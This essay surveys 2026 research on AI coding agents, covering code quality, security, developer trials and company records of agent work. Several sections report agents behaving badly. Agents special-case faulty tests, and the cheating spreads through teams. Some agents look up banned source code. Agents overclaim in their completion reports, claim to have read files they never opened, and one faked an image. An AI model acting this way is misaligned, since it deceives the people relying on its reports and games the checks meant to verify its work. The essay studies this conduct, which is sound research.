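A model can direct other models without writing them instructions. Agents on a team often read each other's code. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested what happens when some of that code is written to cheat.

Vaid gave agents programming problems that each had one faulty test. As a simplified example, suppose a test of an addition function expects 2 + 2 to equal 5. An honest agent writes correct code and fails the test, or reports the fault. A cheating agent adds a special case that returns 5, which the instructions forbid. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, most of which ran OpenAI models.

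Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, they could open a record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. When the record contained only honest work, 4% of agents cheated, compared with 94% when it contained a cheat marked as accepted.

The low starting rate of cheating depends on the wording of the instructions. Vaid's team instructions included a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. With an empty record, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when the instructions included that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 when they didn't. The sentence alone was enough to make cheating seem allowed to many agents. But a teammate's example made a large difference regardless. In an experiment where 44% of Luna agents cheated without seeing an example, a single accepted cheat raised the rate to 96%.

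Vaid added an AI reviewer that approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw the cheats in the record still cheated, even though nearly all the examples were labeled "rejected". The rejected code still showed them how to pass a faulty test that no honest solution could pass. Warnings from honest teammates worked much better when no cheat had been accepted yet. One cheating teammate led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

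In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid planted the first cheater in each network, so these experiments show how cheating spreads but not how often it would begin in a real company. The cheating stopped when the networks moved on to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

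Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid mentions another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### What people still decide

People set the goal in all of these experiments and usually made some decisions about the team too. Codex starts workers only if the user allows it, and Lyu and colleagues gave permission in one sentence. The main agent then decided how many workers to start, how to divide the job and how to combine the results. It typically started 7 to 10 workers. With the same permission, Claude Opus 5.5 was more selective, starting between 4 and 13 workers on four of ten ProgramBench tasks and at most two on the other six. Grok 4.6 and MiniMax-M3 never delegated on the hard tasks where Lyu and colleagues tried them.

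These choices replace work that a lead developer would otherwise do. In two of Li and colleagues' runs, the agents divided the work in ways nobody had prescribed. In one, Kimi Code gave supporting files and checks to eight workers while it wrote the central algorithm of a text-extraction tool itself. It then combined everything and passed every test in just under 8 minutes, compared with 12 minutes when it worked alone. In the other, Codex and a worker wrote competing versions of a game environment, and Codex combined the better parts of each. The result passed 292 of 391 tests, while the version Codex wrote alone didn't compile.

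Lead models are worse at the parts of management that involve timing. When Samway and colleagues let the lead continue while its workers were busy, it often used partial results or finished before the workers did, which lowered scores by about 6 points. Written instructions to collect every report first eliminated this loss. Wilson Lin made similar corrections between runs of the browser project, and Nicholas Carlini designed the method that let his compiler agents work on separate bugs.

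The agents are also poor at judging when to stop, so they did not make that decision in the longest experiments. Whenever an agent said it had finished, it received a prewritten message with the time remaining and an instruction to keep looking for differences. Claude Opus 5.5, working alone on atlas, stopped after an hour with 81.7% of the tests passing, and reached 91.1% in a run that kept it working for four hours.

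## What the code and the working logs show

An agent that stops too early usually still reports that the job is done. Hidden tests can expose the parts that don't work, but somebody has to read the code and the logs to find out whether the program is secure, whether anyone could extend it later, and how the agent got it to work.

### Few files and long functions

Every model-written program in ProgramBench has a human-written original. Yang, Lieret and colleagues compared the two for the 207 model-written programs that passed at least 75% of the hidden tests. The median model-written program had 1,173 lines in 3 files, while the median original had 3,068 lines in 15 files. Programs from the four models they examined more closely had only 10% to 29% as many functions as the originals, and the average function was 8% to 62% longer.

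The shorter code isn't necessarily a bad sign. A program that passes 75% of the tests may be shorter because it lacks some features. The models also often chose Python, which usually needs fewer lines than the C, Go or Rust of the originals. But neither reason explains why so much of the code ended up in so few files.

Judging from the logs, one reason may be that GPT-5.4 wrote nearly all of its final code in a single step. In 39.5% of its runs, it never changed a file after creating it. This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked much more gradually, with a median of 868 commands per program compared with 17 for GPT-5.4, and its functions were still 46% longer than the originals'.

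### Whether the code can be extended later

Structure may matter less if a model will maintain the code, because a model can reread in seconds a 240-line function that a person would get lost in.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this question on real open-source projects in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They removed some functions from a project, had an agent rewrite them, and kept only the rewrites that passed the project's existing tests. An agent then had to make a further change to the project, starting from either the rewrite or the original human code.

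Agents did worse when they started from agent code than from human code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. They did better in three and equally well in one. In 454 cases, only one of the two starting points led to success, and in 64% of those it was the human code. The difference is real but not huge. None of the four models is newer than February 2026.

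The clearest predictor in the code of which version would succeed was a difference in how the human and agent versions handled bad input. For example, the human function might stop with an error when a value was missing, while the agent's function continued with an empty value. When the versions differed in this way, the odds that only the human version would succeed were 1.83 times as high. The length and complexity of the earlier code didn't predict which version would succeed.

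The experiment favours the human code somewhat. The original developers wrote the tests for the later change with their own version in mind, so an agent's function that handled a missing value in a different but sensible way could cause a test to fail. The models may also have seen the human code in training.

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents extend their own programs over three to eight stages, without knowing what later stages would require. One program starts as a tool for searching Python files, and later has to handle other languages and search by the structure of the code. No agent passed every test on any of the 36 problems. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 29 of the 196 stages.

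To track the structure, Orlanski and colleagues give each function a weight:

weight = number of paths × √(lines of code)

Every "if" or loop increases the number of paths. "Erosion" is the share of a program's total weight that sits in functions with more than ten paths. Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, and ten functions with 2 paths and 25 lines each. The first function has a weight of 200, and the others have a weight of 10 each. Only the first has more than ten paths, so the program's erosion is 200/300, or 67%.

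The agents' programs averaged 68%, compared with 34% for 473 human projects. Erosion rose over time in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the human projects. In one run, the main function of a program by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240. The comparison is rough because the human projects include large, mature frameworks, while the agents were writing small new tools.

When the prompt listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 49% to 21%, well below the human average. But the number of stages where it passed every test also fell, from 29 to 18. With these instructions, all three models tested started with tidier code, but it then got worse for every model except GPT-5.4. The tidier code didn't work better, which fits the finding that complexity doesn't predict later failures. Tidiness might still matter to people who have to read the code, but neither experiment tested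 that.

### Tests that agents write themselves

Carlini's compiler agents had ready-made tests, but new software rarely comes with them, so the agent often has to write its own. If those tests are weak, the agent can declare a broken program finished.

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured how good such tests are for 165 of the ProgramBench applications. The agent has to write a full set of tests from a detailed specification, typically over 5,000 words long, without access to the program's code or a working copy.

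To score the tests, the researchers made faulty copies of each application, called mutants, with an average of 74 per application. Each mutant breaks one requirement. The measure of test strength is the mutation score:

mutation score = mutants that fail at least one valid test / all mutants

A test is valid only if the correct program passes it. Without this condition, a test that rejected every program would get a perfect score.

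In one case, the specification requires a search command to accept several files, and the mutant ignores all but the first. Claude Opus 5 wrote a test with two files, which caught the fault. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with only one file, so the mutant passed.

The same models also wrote the applications themselves from the same specifications. The last column shows how many of the benchmark's own tests those applications passed:

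| Model | Mutation score | Valid tests | Tests passed by its own application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents "can build software they cannot verify". The evidence mostly supports this, but the gap between the first and last columns makes the agents look worse at verification than they are. The researchers made the mutants subtle, and 73% of them fail exactly one of the benchmark's own tests, out of a typical 679. A bug that crashes the program on startup would fail hundreds. Opus 5's tests would therefore probably catch more than 55.5% of ordinary bugs. The researchers also give no score for human testers.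 The benchmark's own tests catch every mutant, but only because the researchers threw out any mutant those tests missed.

Nearly all of the stronger models' tests were valid, so misunderstanding the specification wasn't the agents' main problem. Giving Sol a working copy of the program to try out raised its mutation score only from 37.7% to 38.1%. A simpler explanation is that Sol wrote too few tests. It wrote about 80% fewer than the benchmark has, while Opus 5 wrote only 9% fewer. Sol's score rose to 46.5% at a higher reasoning setting, so some of the weakness comes from low reasoning effort.

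But more tests won't fix everything, since the combined tests from Opus 5, Sol and Gemini still missed 41% of the mutants. Some tests ran the right command but hardly checked the result. For example, one application had to generate a script for a particular command-line program, and the mutant generated a script for a different one. Opus 5's test checked only that the script was long and mentioned some commands, so the mutant passed.

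Real specifications are also much worse than the benchmark's. On 30 applications that their developers had documented extensively, Sol scored 25.5% with the benchmark's specification and 4.0% with the developers' documentation. Some of the mutants probably broke behaviour that the documentation didn't describe, which no tester could be expected to guess.

### Looking up the answer

ProgramBench normally blocks internet access, but Yang, Lieret and colleagues also tested four models with access and told them not to look up the original program's code. Nine AI judges then read the log of each run, and a run counted as cheating if at least five found a violation.

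The judges flagged 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20% for Gemini 3 Flash, but only 1% for GPT-5 mini. Looking up source code accounted for 79% to 95% of the first three models' flagged runs.

These rates are less precise than they look, because the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of those models' tasks. In one task, Sonnet 4.6 read the code of some public libraries that the original program used, but not the code of the program itself. Five of the nine judges considered this cheating. In another task, it read a project's published technical documentation, and only four judges considered that cheating, so the run wasn't flagged. People would probably disagree about these cases too.

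Sonnet 4.6's 36% is probably more reliable than Opus 4.6's 21%, because many of the votes on Sonnet 4.6 were unanimous, while more of the votes on Opus 4.6 were split. The instructions prohibited agents from finding and reusing existing open-source code. A customer might be happy with such reuse, but a program that an agent partly looked up is poor evidence that it could have written the program alone.

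### Reports that the work is finished

People who don't read the code rely on the agent's report of its work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 of these reports with the logs of the real conversations between developers and agents that they came from. They found that 37% of the reports contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the agent had established.

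In one conversation, a user complained that some database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and wrote that this ensured the tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's code had discarded every instruction for creating a table because each one began with a comment.

The agent had made a real change in that case, which is typical. Yang, He and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them, and 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In another example, an agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its changes to the wrong place. Sorting out a challenged claim typically took three more messages from the user and under six minutes of agent time, which is tolerable, but these figures cover only the cases where the user noticed a problem.

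*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) found even higher rates in a controlled experiment. It asked agents to review sets of files, for example to decide whether a payment service was ready for release. All the files fitted within the models' context windows. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent saw none of the distinctive lines in at least one file. In 53% of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have read everything, and in another 27% it didn't mention the gap.

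Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. More capable models weren't more honest about incomplete reviews. Claude Opus 5 did best, but 59% of its incomplete reviews were still misleading.

The experiment has only five scenarios, and the researchers made them long and tedious because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore don't apply to every coding task. Smyth and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that training rewards reports that look successful, since claiming to have read a file takes much less work than reading it.

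An agent's admission of failure seems more trustworthy than its claim of success. Wang and colleagues checked the final reports of agents that had built other agents against the logs. Nine reports conflicted with the logs, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the logs.

A second model can catch many false claims, especially when given specific instructions. When Yang, He and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to find false or unsupported claims in a report, it caught 60% of them. A checker built on the same model, with a list of common types of false claim and instructions to compare each claim with the log, caught 87% and raised fewer false alarms.

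### Security flaws in working software

Security flaws are especially easy to miss because the software works normally until someone attacks it. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities in existing software. They removed the code around each flaw, from a few functions up to thousands of lines, and asked agents to write it again. The instructions described what the code should do but didn't mention security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether a known attack succeeded.

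The six models produced working code for 74% to 91% of the tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. Taking more steps didn't help, and agents almost never protected against flaws that depended on an unstated policy, like the one that lets strangers read each other's lists on the to-do list site.

Every task comes from a place where human programmers had already made a dangerous mistake, so the original human code would score zero. The researchers also favoured the harder cases. The result therefore doesn't show that three quarters of all model-written software is insecure. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) chose the 186 tasks in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* the same way. Of the solutions by an agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, 57% worked but only 11.8% were secure. Both results show that agents often make the same mistakes people made.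 To learn whether agents write less secure code than people overall, researchers would have to give both the same ordinary tasks.

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, tested 32 models from seven families on 119 short programming tasks, with 100 attempts at each. In every family, the newest generation wrote more code that was both working and secure than the oldest. But no family closed the gap between how often its code worked and how often it was also secure, and some of the newest commercial models reintroduced memory and arithmetic flaws that their predecessors had avoided. The study covers single functions, not whole applications, and leaves out Anthropic's models.

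#### Asking for security

People can also ask for secure code. Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, had the same agent build six web applications twice, once from an ordinary description and once with a list of security requirements added. The first versions had 51 confirmed flaws in total, and the second versions had 24, none rated high or critical. The number of flaws fell in all six applications, though the agent built each version only once.

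The benefit is harder to pin down in a larger comparison. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports three experiments in which models built the server side of 28 web applications under different instructions. Adding up the results gives:

| Instructions | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 73 of 84 | 51 | 70% |
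| Reminder written to match the attacks | 58 of 84 | 49 | 84% |
| Written security requirements | 67 of 84 | 58 | 87% |

The reminder raised the share of working applications that were secure, but it also broke so many applications that slightly fewer were both working and secure. The written requirements produced seven more working and secure applications than the ordinary instructions, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

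Instructions may help less when an agent adds to an existing project. Zhao and colleagues added hints about the likely vulnerability to their requests, but this didn't solve the problem. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), agents wrote more secure server code when the neighbouring code was secure than when it was insecure. A flaw left unfixed early on could therefore lead to more flaws later.

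Finding that first flaw may still require a person. Andročec tested the applications both by hand and with several automatic scanners, and only the manual testing found the most severe flaw.

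## Trials with developers and records from real work

Maintainers of open-source projects review proposed changes and decide which to accept, so they are well placed to notice a fix that passes the tests but will cause trouble later. METR has asked maintainers to judge changes written by AI, and has timed developers working with and without AI. AI companies have begun to publish records of how much of their own work agents do, though terms like "led" and "unaided" need explanation.

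### What project maintainers would accept

In a March post, METR (2026) described a review by four maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for 95 problem reports, all but 31 of which had passed the benchmark's hidden tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a change. They accepted each change or asked for corrections, as they would in their normal work, and gave a reason.

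METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the model-written changes that pass the tests. This estimate allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency, which METR measured by giving them 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. With this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests, compared with 35 points lower without it.

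The adjustment makes a big difference, but it rests on only 47 changes. With a sample that small, the true acceptance rate for human changes could easily be anywhere from 55% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The share of rejected changes could then be anywhere from about 40% to 60%, so "half" is only a rough estimate. Even so, passing the tests is clearly not enough to get a change accepted.

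The maintainers gave three main kinds of reason: some changes didn't properly fix the reported problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written, for example by being wordy or ignoring the project's standards. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where it hadn't properly fixed the reported problem. With Claude 4 Opus, many changes that would previously have failed the tests had only quality problems, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly reduced those problems. GPT-5 wrote code of considerably lower quality than the Claude models did.

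Some of the decisions to reject working fixes for poor style were probably a matter of taste. Reviewers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to acceptable, so most of the rejected ones were close. But even when METR counted every change above that 80% mark as a success, the models scored only about half as well as they had on the tests.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would read the maintainer's comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems, so it doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. But the review was lenient in one way, because the maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would often ask for in a real project.

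The newest model in the study is also more than a year old. It isn't clear whether the gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance rates has been growing or shrinking. Test scores rose about 10 points a year faster, but the difference drops to 4 points, with a very large margin of error, if METR counts only the models that led the benchmark when they came out.

### Timing developers with and without AI

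METR's best-known result on real work comes from a randomized trial that ran from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). This surprised METR, since the best models of the time could already fix 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers' verdicts may explain a little of the slowdown, because a developer who gets a half-acceptable fix still has to repair it.

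People still cite the 19%, but it describes the tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025, and in a February post METR (2026) reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in 143 projects:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (early 2025) | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
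| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both results from the second trial are consistent with AI making no difference. More seriously, METR doesn't trust the numbers, because the developers had come to like AI too much to take part properly.

#### How the missing tasks distort the result

In surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers said they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided the tasks where AI helps most, those that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two.

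Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each, with or without AI. The other two each take 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. AI would cut the total from 56 hours to 20. But if the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, for fear of having to do them by hand, the remaining tasks take 16 hours either way and the trial shows no benefit.

More developers than before also refused to join, because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers too. One developer who did join finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while the AI agent ran.

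METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the trial shows. It says the error is limited because only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing from the trial, but that minority includes the people who use AI the most.

Some of this had already happened in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes keeping tasks out of it that felt too important or daunting to do without AI, along with large open-ended projects where AI might have helped more. The 19% figure may therefore have slightly overstated the slowdown, even for its time. The participant found it plausible that AI had been slowing the work down a few months earlier, but much less plausible with newer models.

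#### What the speedup might be

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reports an overall speedup of about 6% in METR's data, with estimates from 5% to 25% for particular kinds of task and developer. Filling in the missing tasks and developers with deliberately optimistic values gives a speedup of 20%. That figure is a rough indication of how much the selection could matter and isn't meant as a best guess.

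These estimates describe AI tools from around the end of 2025. The models have improved a lot since, so the speedup today is probably larger, though the trial can't show by how much. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI on all tasks or on none, but then the developers keenest to use AI would be even less likely to sign up.

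Surveys are much cheaper. In May, METR (2026) described one with separate questions about speed and the value of the work. These can differ a lot: a developer with an agent might build an internal dashboard in a tenth of the time, but might not have thought it worth building by hand. METR considers surveys useful but flawed, because people have trouble answering complicated questions about quantities accurately. In its first trial, developers' estimates of their own speedup had already proved unreliable.

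### Epoch AI tries to automate its own jobs

The trials measured whether AI helps a developer, while Epoch AI tested whether a model could replace one of its employees on a particular task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead its general index of AI capabilities.

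The October round of the same project had 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A model had to collect background information and use tools, as a person at Epoch AI would. Each task had a rubric listing what an employee's work would have to get right. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

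Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric on average. They warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because the items the models met may be the easy ones. Any of these results would have been rejected or revised if an employee had handed it in.

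The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgment. Hong and colleagues give some examples:

- The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.
- GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with a token limit that was too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.
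- Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to copy from and still produced a chart crammed with too much information. A human designer made a simple one.

The pilot experiment is the most worrying example for anyone who wants software from an agent. The code ran and produced results, but Astra misinterpreted them, so a test of the program might well have passed.

The finding that no model met the standard somewhat understates what the models can do, though. Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in a single try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If it removes every task that models master, only tasks they fail will remain. A requirement of 100% is also very strict. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written changes they saw, so an employee's first draft might not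 get a perfect score either.

The Remote Labor Index found similar results on far more tasks. It has 240 real freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, including web apps, architecture, animation and product design. A project counts as automated if people judge the AI's work to be at least as good as a professional's. The best agent automated 2.5% of the projects when the test came out, and Claude Fable 5 automated 16.1% about eight months later, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The 16.1% covers all types of project, so it isn't a success rate for software.

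The researchers also tried replacing the human judges with AI. The AI judges ranked the models in the right order but scored them far too high, giving GPT-5.5 almost three times the score it got from people. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture while its 3D model was faulty. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it.

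### OpenAI's record of unaided tasks

AI companies have huge numbers of logs from their own staff using agents for real work every day. People can't read them all, so a model usually has to judge the results.

In November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

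Counting only the tasks an agent completes without help lowers its success rate substantially. In its earlier report, from September, OpenAI noted that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. Counting those tasks as successes for the agent would have more than doubled the rate. An intervention might be a single sentence correcting a misunderstanding, and most people would still be very happy with an agent that needed only that much help over an afternoon.

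For the September report, an AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks where the outcome was uncertain. AI judges were generous in the Remote Labor Index, which is a reason for caution here. However, OpenAI's classifier probably has an easier job, since it looks for evidence of what happened, such as whether a training run started, and doesn't have to judge design. The tasks OpenAI left out may also differ from the rest. For example, a vague request to explore an idea is harder to score and, going by Epoch AI's experience, harder for a model to do well.

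The success rate depends heavily on the kind of work. This table combines OpenAI's figures with others from the same report in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories are broader than others and may overlap.

| Kind of work | Completed without help |
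|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Agents did worst on building environments and on writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. Both jobs involve making complicated software that has to fit into other complicated software. So the 79% for monitoring is impressive, but it has little to do with building programs. TechRadar reports that even work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take a lot of human correction.

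#### Who picked the tasks

OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, and the company warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in what they chose. Suppose, for example, that agents consistently succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks. If monitoring grew from a tenth of the tasks to half, with serving making up the rest, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 52% even though the agents had not improved.

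Something like this may have happened on a smaller scale. According to OpenAI's September report, the use of agents for monitoring runs and for technical help, the two kinds of work at the top of the table, increased notably between January and August. But researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which should have lowered the rate. The change in the mix of tasks probably doesn't explain the whole rise from 23% to 46%, given how much models improved on fixed tests over the same months.

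People also supplied nearly all the important ideas. According to the Russian-language report on OpenAI's figures, researchers who worked on safety and the later stages of training credited people with every key idea behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some who worked on the first stage had developed ideas with Codex, and one said Codex had suggested important ones.

### What Anthropic counts as "written" and "led"

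Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to the document the company published before selling shares to the public. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the document doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line of code or a whole set of changes. The document also doesn't give the share of Claude's code that people edited before the company used it.

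According to an earlier and more specific Anthropic figure, reported in The State of AI, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production software in May 2026. This code had at least passed whatever checks Anthropic applies to production code. The article also objects that people had started misquoting the figure as 80% of engineers having moved to agents.

"Written" therefore means that Claude produced the text of the code. Engineers increasingly direct and review its work. The 90% includes code from tasks Claude handled alone, but also code that an engineer spent an hour explaining or had to request five times. The figure shows that engineers at Anthropic rarely type code any more, which is a huge change, but it doesn't measure how often Claude gets a job right without help.

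#### Does more code mean more work done?

Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. This doesn't necessarily mean they produced 45 times as much useful software. FastRender, for example, had about 80 times as much code as its one-agent rival but wasn't 80 times better.

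Kwa (2026) tried to work out what such numbers imply for researchers' total output. The calculation starts from Anthropic's earlier figure that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2021–2024. Total output must have grown by less, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. Under standard economic assumptions, Kwa finds that coding agents alone more than doubled total output. But the calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

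The jump from eight times to 45 times within one quarter is suspicious. Some of it is probably real, because the value of Claude's work inside the company, measured at customer prices, grew more than 250-fold between January and September. But the two figures use different starting periods, and one counts merged code while the other counts contributions. Kwa's method would give a much larger result for the 45-times figure, and that result would depend even more on the assumption about the quality of each line.

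#### The 26% that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. The measure uses Epoch AI's scale, as explained in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* At level 0, AI isn't involved. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, where AI "leads", it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, AI would find the problem, decide what to do about it, build and test a solution, and put it into use with no person involved.

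Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above and none reached level 5, so Claude did about two thirds of it under close direction.

As with the code, people at Anthropic decide what to work on, even when Claude leads. The measure describes how people and Claude divided the work, not how often Claude's attempts failed, so it shouldn't be compared with OpenAI's 46%. A company could let agents lead a quarter of its work even if they failed at half of what they tried, as long as people could tell which attempts had failed.

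Anthropic estimated the levels from Slack messages and other internal documents. People don't discuss everything on Slack, and a task that went smoothly may leave few messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges two problems with such measures, the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. The exact figure of 26% is therefore not very reliable, but a rise from under 1% in six months is too large to be noise if Anthropic used the same method throughout.

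### Are the benchmarks wrong by a factor of 30?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that the company records contradict the forecasts people draw from METR's time horizons. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks with a length of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

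His estimates from benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google (roughly six hours) and 33 times as long for OpenAI (roughly nine hours). He argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict. He thinks forecasters had to rely on benchmarks when nothing else existed, but should now switch to the real data.

Part of the gap comes from how Naam gets his benchmark figures. He calculates the six and nine hours from the models' scores on Epoch AI's general index, using a rule of thumb that every five points double the 80% horizon. METR hasn't measured those lengths for these models. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he shows is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. The records are shorter than that by a factor of 15 for OpenAI and 27 for Google, instead of 33 and 41. The comparison is crude because the models are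 different, but it shows how much the larger factors depend on extrapolation.

Another part of the gap comes from how well the person doing the task knows the project. METR's times are for newcomers. Naam accepts that an expert could be up to ten times faster, but points out that his gaps, 33 and 41 times, are larger than that. Dividing them by ten, however, leaves a factor of only three or four. Dividing by 18, the largest difference METR found between contractors and maintainers, would leave about two. How much of the gap this explains depends on whose speed OpenAI and Google had in mind when they estimated how long each task would take a person.

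#### The slow growth depends on the 80%

OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check of the growth. The table below fits the same kind of curve that METR uses to the two rates for each month, treating the tasks as if they all had the middle length of their range:

| Month | 2–4 hour tasks | 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% length | Implied 80% length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 50 min | 13 min |
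| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2 h 15 min | 16 min |

The 80% length in October agrees with Naam's 16 minutes, though the exact match is luck because he adjusted his figure. The 80% length hardly grew between March and October, which supports his point. But the 50% length grew to more than two and a half times its March value, doubling about every five months. That growth is substantial, though slower than the latest trend on METR's tasks.

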